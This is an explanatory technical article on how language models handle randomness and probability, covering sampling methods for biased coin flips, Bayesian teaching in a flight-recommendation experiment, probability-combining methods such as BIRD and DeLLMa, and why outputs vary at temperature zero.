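Xiao and colleagues tested verbalized rejection sampling on four models, with 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1 and 100 draws for each. They added up the differences between each target and the observed share of ones. For Llama 3.1 70B, the total fell from 19.81 when the model drew numbers directly to 6.08 with the method, or from about 20 percentage points per target to about 6. A perfect random source would still differ from the target by about 3 points on average in samples of 100, so roughly half of the remaining error was probably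 chance. The method also reduced the error for the other three models, in most cases by more than half.

A model that can't flip a 30% coin does better at accepting 43% of the ones, though that is also a random choice, because much of the result no longer depends on the model's randomness. The program's coin supplies the variation between 0 and 1, and accepting every 0 requires no random choice. Xiao and colleagues found that models made almost no errors when the correct acceptance rate was 100%.

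Errors in accepting 1s also change the final share less than the same errors in direct drawing. If the model accepts every 0 and a share a of the 1s, the final share of 1s is a / (1 + a). For a target of 30%, the model should accept about 43% of the 1s. If it accepts 53% instead, the final share is about 35%, an error of 5 points. The same 10-point error in direct drawing would produce 40%. The benefit is smaller for rare outcomes. With a target of 1%, the correct acceptance rate is also about 1%, and accepting an extra 10 points would produce about 10% 1s, compared with 11% from direct drawing.

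The wording of the prompt also helps, though nobody has fully explained why. The researchers removed the outside coin by always proposing a 1 and treating the model's decision to accept or reject it as the draw. Llama's total error was 11.86, compared with 19.81 for direct drawing and 6.08 for the full method. Better arithmetic does not explain the improvement. In these tests, Llama often left out the division by the larger ratio. Following that mistaken calculation exactly would make the acceptance rate for ones 60% and their final share 37.5%. When the researchers told Llama to include the division, it calculated correctly, but the full method's error rose slightly, to 7.36.

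Some bias therefore remains, and Llama's was clearest for targets between 20% and 50%. The method is mainly useful when a modest error is acceptable and the language model has to make the choice itself, as in research on how models make random choices. In other cases, a program that can flip a fair coin can usually draw from the target directly. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that outside samplers are more efficient, but they hope to extend the method to distributions that a user can describe only in words, for which a program would have no formula.

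### A random string as the source of chance

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) adds an instruction to the prompt for the model to write a random string and then use it to make the choice. This method needs no external source of randomness or repeated requests.

For example, a model might write the string "k7Qz", although real strings should be longer. The standard numerical codes of these characters are 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. Dividing 365 by 10 leaves a remainder of 5. If remainders of 0, 1 and 2 stand for "one" and the other seven for "zero", the answer is zero. Models often chose this kind of calculation themselves.

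Adding character codes and checking whether the sum is odd or even can turn many biased characters into a nearly fair coin flip. If each code has a 70% chance of being odd, independently of the others, the sum of ten codes has a 50.005% chance of being even. Characters in a model's string aren't fully independent, but Misaki and Akiba prove that a related method still works with some dependence, provided that no character becomes too predictable.

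The experiment covered five models, with ten sets of 100 draws for each target. The table shows Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, multiplied by 1,000. Lower values are better. In the nine-way choice, one option has a probability of 36% and the others have 8% each.

| Model | 30/70 coin, plain prompt | 30/70 coin, with string | Nine-way choice, plain prompt | Nine-way choice, with string |
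|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111.5 | 3.5 | 297.3 | 44.9 |
| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 | 290.3 | 34.2 |
| o4-mini | 86.1 | 13.1 | 61.6 | 18.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 109.5 | 2.5 | 260.6 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 138.2 | 18.1 |
| Random number generator | 1.9 | – | 13.7 | – |

GPT-4o's score of 117.3 is what a model gets by choosing the likelier side of the coin every time. With the string, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 performed almost as well as a true random number generator, while GPT-4o and o4-mini were still clearly worse. The method also let a model break even on average at rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns.

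These results are surprising because similar approaches have failed. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a sampling procedure to follow step by step, which reduced its average error only from 0.52 to 0.48. The procedure starts with a number that the model is supposed to pick at random but doesn't. Gu and colleagues saw the same problem when models chose the starting value for a random number algorithm. A likely explanation is that models pick the same number, such as 42, again and again, whereas a long string can differ in many places.

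The advantage disappears if the model uses only the first character, which Misaki and Akiba identify as a risk. They also found that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often couldn't do the calculation properly. String Seed of Thought is enough for someone who has only a chat window and a capable model and can tolerate small errors, but a lottery or a security patrol needs something more reliable.

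### Listing the options with their probabilities

Verbalized Sampling, another prompting method from 2025, uses models' ability to describe distributions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, then drawing one joke from the list. Software should do the drawing, because the model's usual biases can return if it picks from its own list.

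When the user has already stated the probabilities, the list only repeats them. The method is more useful when the user doesn't know the options or how common they are. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o how the public would answer 100 survey questions. The distributions it described were on average 0.22 away from the real results, compared with 0.46 when it answered as a series of invented people. An error of 0.22 would still be serious in an opinion poll.

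A stated distribution can also be consistent but wrong. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models how likely travellers were to choose each of 300 airports. Each model's top choices stabilised after a few requests, but the distributions varied greatly between models, even within the same family.

Someone who only wants variety may not need the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. Verbalized Sampling is enough when a rough estimate from the model will do, such as when varying the names in a set of stories.

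### Using a random number generator

If the probabilities are known and ordinary software is available, a random number generator is the best choice. To simulate a survey in which 30% of respondents answer "yes", a program can draw a number between 0 and 1 for each respondent, choose "yes" if it is below 0.3, and prompt the model only to write the respondent's explanation. The program then sets the proportions, except when the model's text contradicts the answer it was given.

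The model can also convert a random number into a choice itself. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.639 and a list of seven colours. Multiplying 0.639 by 7 gives 4.48, which is in the fifth of seven equal intervals, and the model correctly chose the fifth colour. In tests with the digits 0 to 9, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed when each request included a new random number. In tests with normal distributions, models needed at least 8 billion parameters to pass.

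Letting a model write and run its own code doesn't guarantee random results. A random number generator computes its sequence from a starting value called a seed. Gemini models called the right Python function but didn't set a seed, and the environment apparently used the same seed for each request, so the results stopped varying. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed solved this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction. Even with time-based seeds, requests sent at almost the same moment could produce similar results. Gu and colleagues recommend a sampling tool that keeps its state between requests, so that each request continues the same random sequence.

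A model's plain answer is good enough for two friends deciding who does the dishes, unless one of them knows which side the model favors. GPT-4o answered heads in 85% of Jang and colleagues' coin flips.

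## Learning from partial evidence: the flight recommendation experiment

An assistant that books flights has to work out probabilities itself, because a traveller's earlier choices show only part of what they want. This differs from a request for a 30% coin flip, where the user gives the probability.

Suppose a traveller cares most about either price or duration, and the assistant starts by giving each possibility a probability of 50%. A traveller who cares most about price picks the cheapest flight 90% of the time. One who cares most about duration still picks it 40% of the time, for instance because it is also the fastest. If the traveller picks the cheapest flight, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that price matters most:

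(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.45 / 0.65 ≈ 69%

The rule multiplies each hypothesis's earlier probability (the prior) by the probability of the observed choice under that hypothesis, then divides by the total. The result (the posterior) becomes the prior for the next choice.

| Traveller's choice | Price matters most | Duration matters most |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 50% |
| Cheapest flight | 69% | 31% |
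| Cheapest flight again | 84% | 16% |
| A more expensive flight | 46% | 54% |

The one expensive choice outweighs the two cheap ones because a traveller who cares most about price picks the expensive flight only 10% of the time, while the other kind of traveller picks it 60% of the time. The order of the three choices doesn't affect the result, because the rule multiplies the same numbers in any order.

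### Five rounds with a simulated traveller

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models learn from choices in this way. In each of five rounds, a model saw three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommended one, and a simulated user then revealed which they preferred. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of three flights without giving feedback. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

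Each user has a preference for each of the four features, from −1 (strongly prefers low values) to 1 (strongly prefers high values) in steps of 0.5. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one whose preferences are all 0. A user scores a flight by multiplying each feature, scaled from 0 to 1, by the matching preference and adding up the results. The user then chooses the flight with the highest score.

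The researchers compared the models with the Bayesian Assistant, an ordinary program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. It starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. Simulated users never choose against their preferences, so each update rules out the users who would have chosen differently. The program averages the preferences of those who remain and recommends the flight that scores highest under the average.

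An invented example with two features and four possible users shows the steps. Flight A has a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.9, and flight B has a price of 0.8 and a duration of 0.2.

| Preference for price | Preference for duration | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | −0.65 | −0.90 | A |
| −1 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.80 | A |
| −1 | −1 | −1.10 | −1.00 | B |
| −0.5 | −1 | −1.00 | −0.60 | B |

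If the user picks A, only the users in the top two rows remain possible, and their average preferences are −1 for price and −0.25 for duration. The next choice is between flight C (price 0.5, duration 0.3) and flight D (price 0.4, duration 0.9). The program recommends C because it scores slightly higher on those averages. The user in the first row would choose C and the one in the second would choose D, so the user's choice will show which of them the program is dealing with.

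### Most models stopped improving early

The table shows how often each model's recommendations were right after one round and after five. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

| | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
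| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

The small models were barely better than guessing and learned almost nothing from four more choices. Llama 3 70B improved more than the human participants did, but after five rounds it was only as accurate as the Bayesian Assistant was after one.

In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) explain that untrained models often rely on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight. These assumptions work reasonably well for real travellers. When Qiu and colleagues used the choices of 500 people instead of simulated users, the untrained models did well from the start but still didn't improve as they saw more choices.

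Gemma 2 9B didn't improve with extra rounds, step-by-step prompts or a description of what the Bayesian Assistant had inferred about the user. With that description, Gemma recommended the right flight only 38% of the time. But when the researchers asked Gemma to rate the user's preferences and had a program choose a flight from those ratings, the program was right 62% of the time. So Gemma had trouble both inferring preferences and using them to choose a flight.

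### Examples in the prompt

Each round adds another example to the prompt, and the model has to learn from these examples while its parameters stay fixed. *Everything Is Prediction* describes a theory of how this could work. If the training text came from many sources or patterns, a model could treat the prompt as evidence about which pattern it is continuing, and update its predictions roughly according to Bayes' rule.

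Coin flips are a simpler test of this idea than flights, because each flip is direct evidence about the one unknown, the coin's bias. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) state their finding in their title, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. The number of flips matters if a model starts with a wrong assumption. Suppose its prior is equivalent to having already seen 8 heads in 10 flips, but the coin lands heads 30% of the time. After 10 real flips with 3 heads, a perfect Bayesian would estimate (8 + 3) / 20 = 55%. After 100 flips with 30 heads, the estimate would be 38 / 110, or about 35%. A model can therefore give a poor estimate after a few flips even if it updates correctly.

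Models don't always update correctly, though. *Everything Is Prediction* points out that reordering the examples can change their predictions, which shouldn't happen under Bayes' rule if the examples are interchangeable. More examples don't always help, either. Gemma 2 9B was no better at recommending flights after 30 rounds than after 5.

### Training on guesses instead of right answers

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on 6,240 five-round conversations, ten for each simulated user. In one version of the conversations, the assistant always recommended the flight the user preferred. In the other, it gave the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The researchers call the second approach Bayesian teaching.

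The models were trained only on flights but also tested on hotels and on a simulated shop with real products. The table shows accuracy after five rounds. For flights and hotels, the last column gives the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy. Such a program would be hard to write for the shop, so the shop's entry gives the accuracy of models trained directly on shopping.

| Task | Model | Untrained | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses | Comparison |
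|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% | 81% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% | 81% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% | 81% |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% | 81% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% | 81% |
| Shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% | 82% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% | 81% |

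Training on the guesses worked better than training on the right answers in all nine comparisons. The shopping results are more convincing than the flight results, because the products and the users' wishes were quite different from anything in the training conversations. Those conversations covered all 624 kinds of user in the flight test. On shopping, though, Qwen scored only 3 points higher when trained on guesses than when trained on right answers.

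The two-feature example suggests why a model can learn more from a teacher that is often wrong than from the right answers. After the user picks flight A, two possible users remain. Their histories are identical, but the right answer in the next round is C for one and D for the other. A model trained on right answers gets both as targets and can't predict which will come up. The Bayesian Assistant recommends C in both cases, so a model trained on its guesses can learn what to recommend from the evidence available at that point.

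A model trained on enough right answers might still learn how often each flight is correct. But Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement from adding training examples, so unpredictable targets may not be the whole explanation.

The researchers did rule out two other explanations. Random mistakes don't have the same effect. When they replaced 40% of the right answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45%. The Bayesian Assistant also started with an advantage, because it correctly assumed that all users were equally common. When the researchers gave the assistant a prior opposite to Gemma's assumptions, Gemma still reached 66% after training, compared with 76% with the correct prior.

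After training, Gemma was also more accurate than its teacher, the Bayesian Assistant, when simulated users chose against their preferences in 10% to 60% of rounds. The Bayesian Assistant assumes that users always follow their preferences, so one inconsistent choice can make it permanently rule out the user's true preferences. The traveller in the opening example had a 10% chance of making such a choice, and a program that allowed for these exceptions would probably have done better.

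### Whether choices follow from beliefs

A model could imitate the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations without keeping track of what the user wants. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the trained models do keep track, concentrating on Gemma. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to estimate from the model's internal activity the probability the model assigned to each preference. They call these estimates the model's beliefs.

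The version trained on guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant in 84% of cases, compared with 69% for the version trained on right answers. When the researchers put each version's beliefs into the Bayesian Assistant's formula, agreement rose to 86% and 78%. So the version trained on guesses made nearly full use of its beliefs, and most of its remaining disagreements with the Bayesian Assistant came from the beliefs themselves. The other version had useful information about the user that it didn't use in its recommendations. Because probes can miss part of what a model has stored, the 2-point gap may understate how much information the version trained on guesses left unused.

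A probe can pick up information that doesn't affect the model's answer. To check for this, Tsvilodub and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to resemble that of a conversation with, for example, a user who strongly prefers low prices. They then tested whether the recommendation changed when it should and not otherwise. The version trained on guesses scored 0.77 and the other version scored 0.52, where 0.5 is about chance. Moving beliefs from the first version into the second raised the second's score only to 0.61, so better beliefs explain only part of the difference.

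*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates wrong beliefs from wrong decisions without looking inside the model. Its prompts contain a table of past cases, each with up to five yes/no features and an outcome. In one request, the model estimates the probability of a positive outcome for a new case. In another, it decides whether to label the case positive, given the penalty for each kind of mistake.

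Suppose the penalty is 2 for a false alarm and 8 for a missed positive, and the true probability of a positive is 30%. The average penalty is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for labelling the case positive and 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 for labelling it negative. Positive is the better label whenever the probability is above 20%. The method first calculates the extra penalty from following the model's stated probability instead of the true one, then the further penalty from the decision the model actually made.

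| Stated probability | Decision | Cost of wrong belief | Cost of not following it | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Positive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 35% | Negative | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 15% | Negative | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 15% | Positive | 1 | −1 | 0 |

An estimate of 35% is slightly wrong but leads to the same decision as 30%. In the last row, the two errors cancel out, so someone who checked only the decision would miss both.

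In the simple cases, with no features or one, three recent models made no errors that lost value: GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort. With five features, Gemini and Claude lost value mainly through wrong beliefs. Some of this loss may reflect how the models interpreted the prompt, which didn't say that the true probability depended only on how many features were present. Losses fell when Sun and colleagues instead calculated that probability from the exact combination of features.

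GPT-5.5 without reasoning often chose badly, even in simple cases. When the researchers gave it the probability directly, it still chose the better label only 87% to 90% of the time.

They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with different rewards. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved its beliefs but had much less effect on decisions it made in a separate conversation. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but barely changed the beliefs, and rewarding both improved both. Even without training, the model made better decisions when it stated its probability first in the same conversation.

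In the flight experiment, training on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations also made Gemma's and Llama's stated beliefs about users much more accurate, but Qwen's hardly changed. Training a model to make better choices therefore doesn't guarantee that its stated probabilities will be reliable.

### BIRD and DeLLMa

If a model has the relevant knowledge but combines it badly, a program can do the combining. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, apply this to questions with two possible outcomes, such as whether a city should build a charging station at a particular site:

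1. The model describes situations that would favour each outcome and summarizes them as a list of factors, such as traffic and parking, with possible values for each.
2. It rates how likely the outcome is for 128 random combinations of values, on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".
3. A program finds the probability for each value that best reproduces those ratings.
4. The model reads a description of the actual site and identifies which values it implies. The program then combines their probabilities and averages over the factors that the description doesn't mention.

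Suppose heavy traffic alone gives a probability of 80% and good parking alone gives 70%. BIRD combines them as 0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 90%. If poor parking alone gives 30%, heavy traffic with poor parking gives 63%. When the description mentions traffic but not parking, BIRD averages the 90% and 63% to get 77%.

To test the method, people judged 350 pairs of conditions that supported the same outcome, deciding which condition supported it more strongly or whether the two were equal. BIRD's probabilities matched these judgements with an F1 score (a measure of correct classification from 0 to 1) of 0.59, with either of two open Llama models. GPT-4's direct probability estimates scored 0.29, slightly worse than guessing. GPT-4 scored 0.54 when it saw both conditions at once, so it was much better at comparing conditions than at estimating a probability for each.

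BIRD helped less when the task was only to pick the more likely outcome. With Llama 3.1 70B, it was 1.5 to 1.7 points more accurate than step-by-step prompting on three datasets. With Llama 2 70B, it was 2.4 points more accurate on one dataset and 2.8 and 4.8 points less accurate on the other two.

*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adds the user's goals to the calculation. The model lists unknown factors that could affect a decision, suggests a few values for each, and rates in words how likely each value is. A program converts these ratings into probabilities. The model ranks combinations of an action and a possible future according to the user's goals. The program uses these rankings to estimate a utility, a number for how good each result would be, and picks the action with the highest average utility.

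Suppose a farmer is choosing between apples and avocados, and the chance of a drought is 60%. Apples have a utility of 6 in a drought and 7 otherwise, and avocados have 2 and 10. The expected utility is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 7 = 6.4 for apples and 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 for avocados, so the program recommends apples. In tests on choosing crops and stocks, Liu and colleagues report accuracy up to 40% higher than with competing methods, though a typical gain would be smaller.

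Both methods depend heavily on the list of factors. If the model leaves drought off the farmer's list and ranks the crops as if the weather will be normal, the program will recommend avocados even though its arithmetic is correct. BIRD assumes its list is complete. If a description matches none of the factors, BIRD returns "unknown", and a developer can use an ordinary prompt instead. But if the charging site has heavy traffic and floods every winter, and flooding isn't on the list, BIRD will still give 77%. Feng and colleagues left the "unknown" cases out of their tests, so the results don't show how often the lists lacked a relevant factor. They found that describing situations first, instead of listing factors directly, raised accuracy by about 4 points, probably because it produced more complete lists.

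A longer list can cause errors too, because both methods treat the factors as independent. If BIRD's list includes "busy road" and "heavy traffic" as separate factors, each at 80%, the program counts nearly the same evidence twice and gets 94%. People can at least read and correct the list before relying on the result, which they can't do when the model gives a probability directly.

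## The same request 1,000 times at temperature zero

BIRD ends with an ordinary calculation, so it gives 77% every time its inputs are the same. A language model's output can vary even at temperature zero, though many people expect it not to because greedy decoding involves no random draw. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times and generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

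All 1,000 completions began with the same 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". This difference was harmless, since Queens is part of New York City. The 8 completions can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 versions later on.

### Why other people's requests change the answer

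Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 1,000 and 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

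The rounding errors in a language model are much smaller, but there are many of them. Thinking Machines Lab showed how easily they arise by adding eight numbers, whose exact total is zero, in 10,000 random orders. The additions gave 102 different results, all extremely close to zero.

In a language model, the order of the additions depends on how many requests the server is handling. Servers combine requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, because a graphics processor (GPU) has many cores and works most efficiently when all of them are busy. With a large batch, each core can add up a whole list of numbers by itself. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may divide a list of 1,000 numbers into four lists of 250, give each to a different core and then combine the four sums. This changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding.

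The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service, which a user can't see or control, so the same request can get slightly different scores at quiet and busy times. The server would still reproduce every response exactly if everyone sent the same requests again and they fell into the same batches.

In a popular explanation, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute the changing order to chance differences in the timing of the many calculations that a GPU runs in parallel (*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*). Thinking Machines Lab considers this misleading. Its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time. They also point out that models normally generate text without any operation whose order depends on which core finishes first. This fits an older result by Atil and colleagues, who got varying outputs from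 Llama 3 8B on a hosted service but repeatable ones on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations.

Commercial services have the same problem. *GYROval* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that identical inputs can produce different outputs at temperature zero. Batching and rounding cause this together, although *GYROval* attributes it to batching rather than rounding. When the batch changes, the order of the additions can change, and rounding makes the result depend on that order.

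### Why near-ties matter most

A tiny change in the scores affects greedy decoding only if it changes which token scores highest. Yuan and colleagues give an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format that many services use. In one run, the most likely next tokens were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. On a different system setup, "have" led with 46.65%, and "know" had 46.64%.

The first pair of probabilities implies a gap of 0.125 between the two scores. That is the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers in the range from 16 to 32, so the two words were probably one rounding step apart in one run and tied in the other. The table shows what happens if rounding shrinks the gap between two tokens by 0.125, ignoring all other tokens.

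| Gap between the scores | Leader's probability | After the change | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 49.4% | Changes |
| 0.85 | 70.1% | 67.4% | Stays the same |
| 4.6 | 99.0% | 98.9% | Stays the same |

Measurements confirm that the changes happen at near-ties. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran models in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format, on the same hardware. The small model TinyLlama-1.1B gave different texts in the two formats for 59 of 100 mathematics problems. Where the texts first differed, the median gap between the top two scores was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases the BF16 scores were exactly equal. In comparable texts that stayed the same, the median gap was 5.9.

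The table also shows that the same change in the scores moves a probability of 70% much more than one of 99%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in tests that ran each prompt 50 times alongside varying numbers of other requests. The scores of likely and unlikely tokens varied by similar amounts, but the probabilities moved noticeably only between about 10% and 90%. The results were much the same on four kinds of GPU and for models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. At temperatures above zero, these shifts slightly change how often the model picks each token, even when the tokens' ranking stays the same.

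One changed token can change the rest of the text, because the model computes every later token from the text so far. Longer responses contain more near-ties, so they have more chances to change. If each token had a 0.2% chance of changing, a 20-token answer would stay the same 96% of the time and a 1,000-token answer 14% of the time. Atil and colleagues found that longer outputs varied more.

### How much answers and scores vary

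Most of this variation is in wording. In 2024, Atil and colleagues gave five models multiple-choice questions from eight tasks, running each question ten times at temperature zero. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions, but its full text was identical for only 36.8%.

Answers were much less consistent in college mathematics, where GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for only half of the questions. It answered 88% of the questions correctly at least once and 44% correctly every time. Scores for a whole test vary less, because gains on some questions offset losses on others, but the best and worst of ten runs still differed by up to 15 percentage points on some tasks. These models are now old, and the researchers had no control over the services that ran them.

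Yuan and colleagues ran four open models in 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, was the least stable. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 9.15 points, and the length of its responses varied by about 9,000 tokens. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On a larger set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points, even though more than 90% of the responses differed between setups. A difference of a few points between two models on a small test could therefore come from the hardware.

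For some tasks, the differences have little or no effect on whether the output is correct. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 different versions of the code in each experiment at temperature zero, and every version was correct. They differed in things like variable names and comments. Du and colleagues found something similar when they switched number formats with Qwen2.5-3B. On programming tasks, the outputs from the two formats were identical only 26% of the time, but 98% of the time they either both passed the tests or both failed. On school mathematics, however, the switch changed whether the final answer was right for 19% of the problems.

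### The fix and what it costs

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the operations that add up long lists so that they add in the same order for every batch size, a property called batch invariance. The hardest operation to change was attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. Ordinary software may divide a list of 1,000 items into however many equal parts will keep the cores busy. The new version always uses parts of 256, with the remaining 232 in a last part, so the divisions stay in the same places however many cores are free.

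With these changes, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. The researchers measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. On one GPU, 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. Improving the attention step reduced this to 42 seconds, about 62% longer than with the ordinary software.

Less than two weeks later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode, based on this method, for SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models. In one test with 50 trials, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same text, and the new mode produced one. Responses in the new mode took 34% longer on average with two of the three attention programs that SGLang supports, and 45% to 55% longer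 with the third. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

Another such program, vLLM, has a batch-invariant setting. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes it as a beta feature, though the list of tested models is long and includes DeepSeek-R1 and the larger of OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models. Both programs can make random sampling repeatable as well as greedy decoding. If a developer supplies the same seed each time, the model gives the same response even at a temperature of 0.7.

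Much of the demand for exactly reproducible outputs comes from reinforcement learning. Developers often use one program to generate a model's responses and another to update the model, and small numerical differences between the two can make training unstable. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's reward collapsed partway through training when these differences were left uncorrected. Training ran smoothly when both programs computed exactly the same numbers, although a standard mathematical correction also worked.

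Batch invariance doesn't remove every cause of variation. Changing the number of GPUs can also alter the order of additions, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* presents a method for keeping results identical in that case. Changing the number format is harder to correct for. In experiments by Du and colleagues, repeated runs within one format matched exactly, but 49% to 100% of the texts differed between BF16 and FP16, depending on the model and task. An auditor could fail to reproduce a logged answer just because the second server uses a different format from the first.

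More precise arithmetic reduces the problem at its source. When Yuan and colleagues used 32-bit numbers, only 2.2% of the small DeepSeek model's responses to the 500 mathematics problems differed between setups. But this doubles the memory and time needed, so Du and colleagues' software repeats only the last step of the calculation in 32 bits, and only when the gap between the top two scores is below 0.001, which happens for about 1% of tokens. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points and added less than 4% to the time. The benefit disappeared when the server handled eight or more requests at once, so the method would help little on a busy service.

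According to *GYROval*, companies that offer models over the internet don't guarantee repeatable output. Anyone who needs it has to run an open model and keep the hardware, software and number format fixed.

### Repeatability and certainty

Repeatable output doesn't show how sure a model is. A fully repeatable server will return 1,000 identical greedy responses whether the model gives its answer a probability of 51% or 99%, because greedy decoding picks the higher score even when the gap is small, as in the earlier example with scores of 2.0 and 1.9. In the Feynman experiment, "Queens" appeared in 99.2% of the texts, but that is how often rounding left "Queens" in front, not the probability the model gave it. Since rounding could change the order, the two options were probably almost equally likely.

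*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a case that shows how misleading a single greedy answer can be. Manny has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents won't sign him up again if the cost per class he attends is more than $10. How many can he miss? He has to attend at least six, so the answer is four. Qwen2-7B answered four with greedy decoding, but when the researchers sampled 128 responses at temperature 1, 89% were wrong.

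The greedy answer was also partly luck. The model calculated that each class cost $6, then subtracted 6 from the ten classes, which makes no sense but happens to give four. A server with repeatable output would return four every time, and a reader could discover how unreliable the answer was only by looking at the samples or reading the working carefully.

Greedy decoding is still often the better way to get an answer. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, the same model scored 83.5% with greedy decoding and averaged 72.0% with sampling. It is sensible to use the greedy answer and take some samples at a higher temperature to see how stable it is.

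### Checking how close the alternatives were

Checking token probabilities takes the least computation, because it requires only one response. The probabilities work well when the answer is one token, such as "yes". Fu and colleagues suggest that they could also show how easily rounding could change a response, since they reveal near-ties between tokens. But many commercial services don't provide them, and in a long response they mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording.

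Repeated sampling requires only the text of the responses. *I asked AI to count my carbs 27000 times*, a post on the diabetes blog Diabettech, describes a test in which several models estimated the carbohydrates in meals from 13 photos. The author sent each model the same photo of a paella more than 500 times. People with diabetes may use such estimates to choose a dose of insulin, so the post also converts the differences between estimates into units of insulin.

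| Model | Typical variation for one photo | Largest difference in insulin dose |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 13.6 units |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 16.6 units |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 16.2 units |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 42.9 units |

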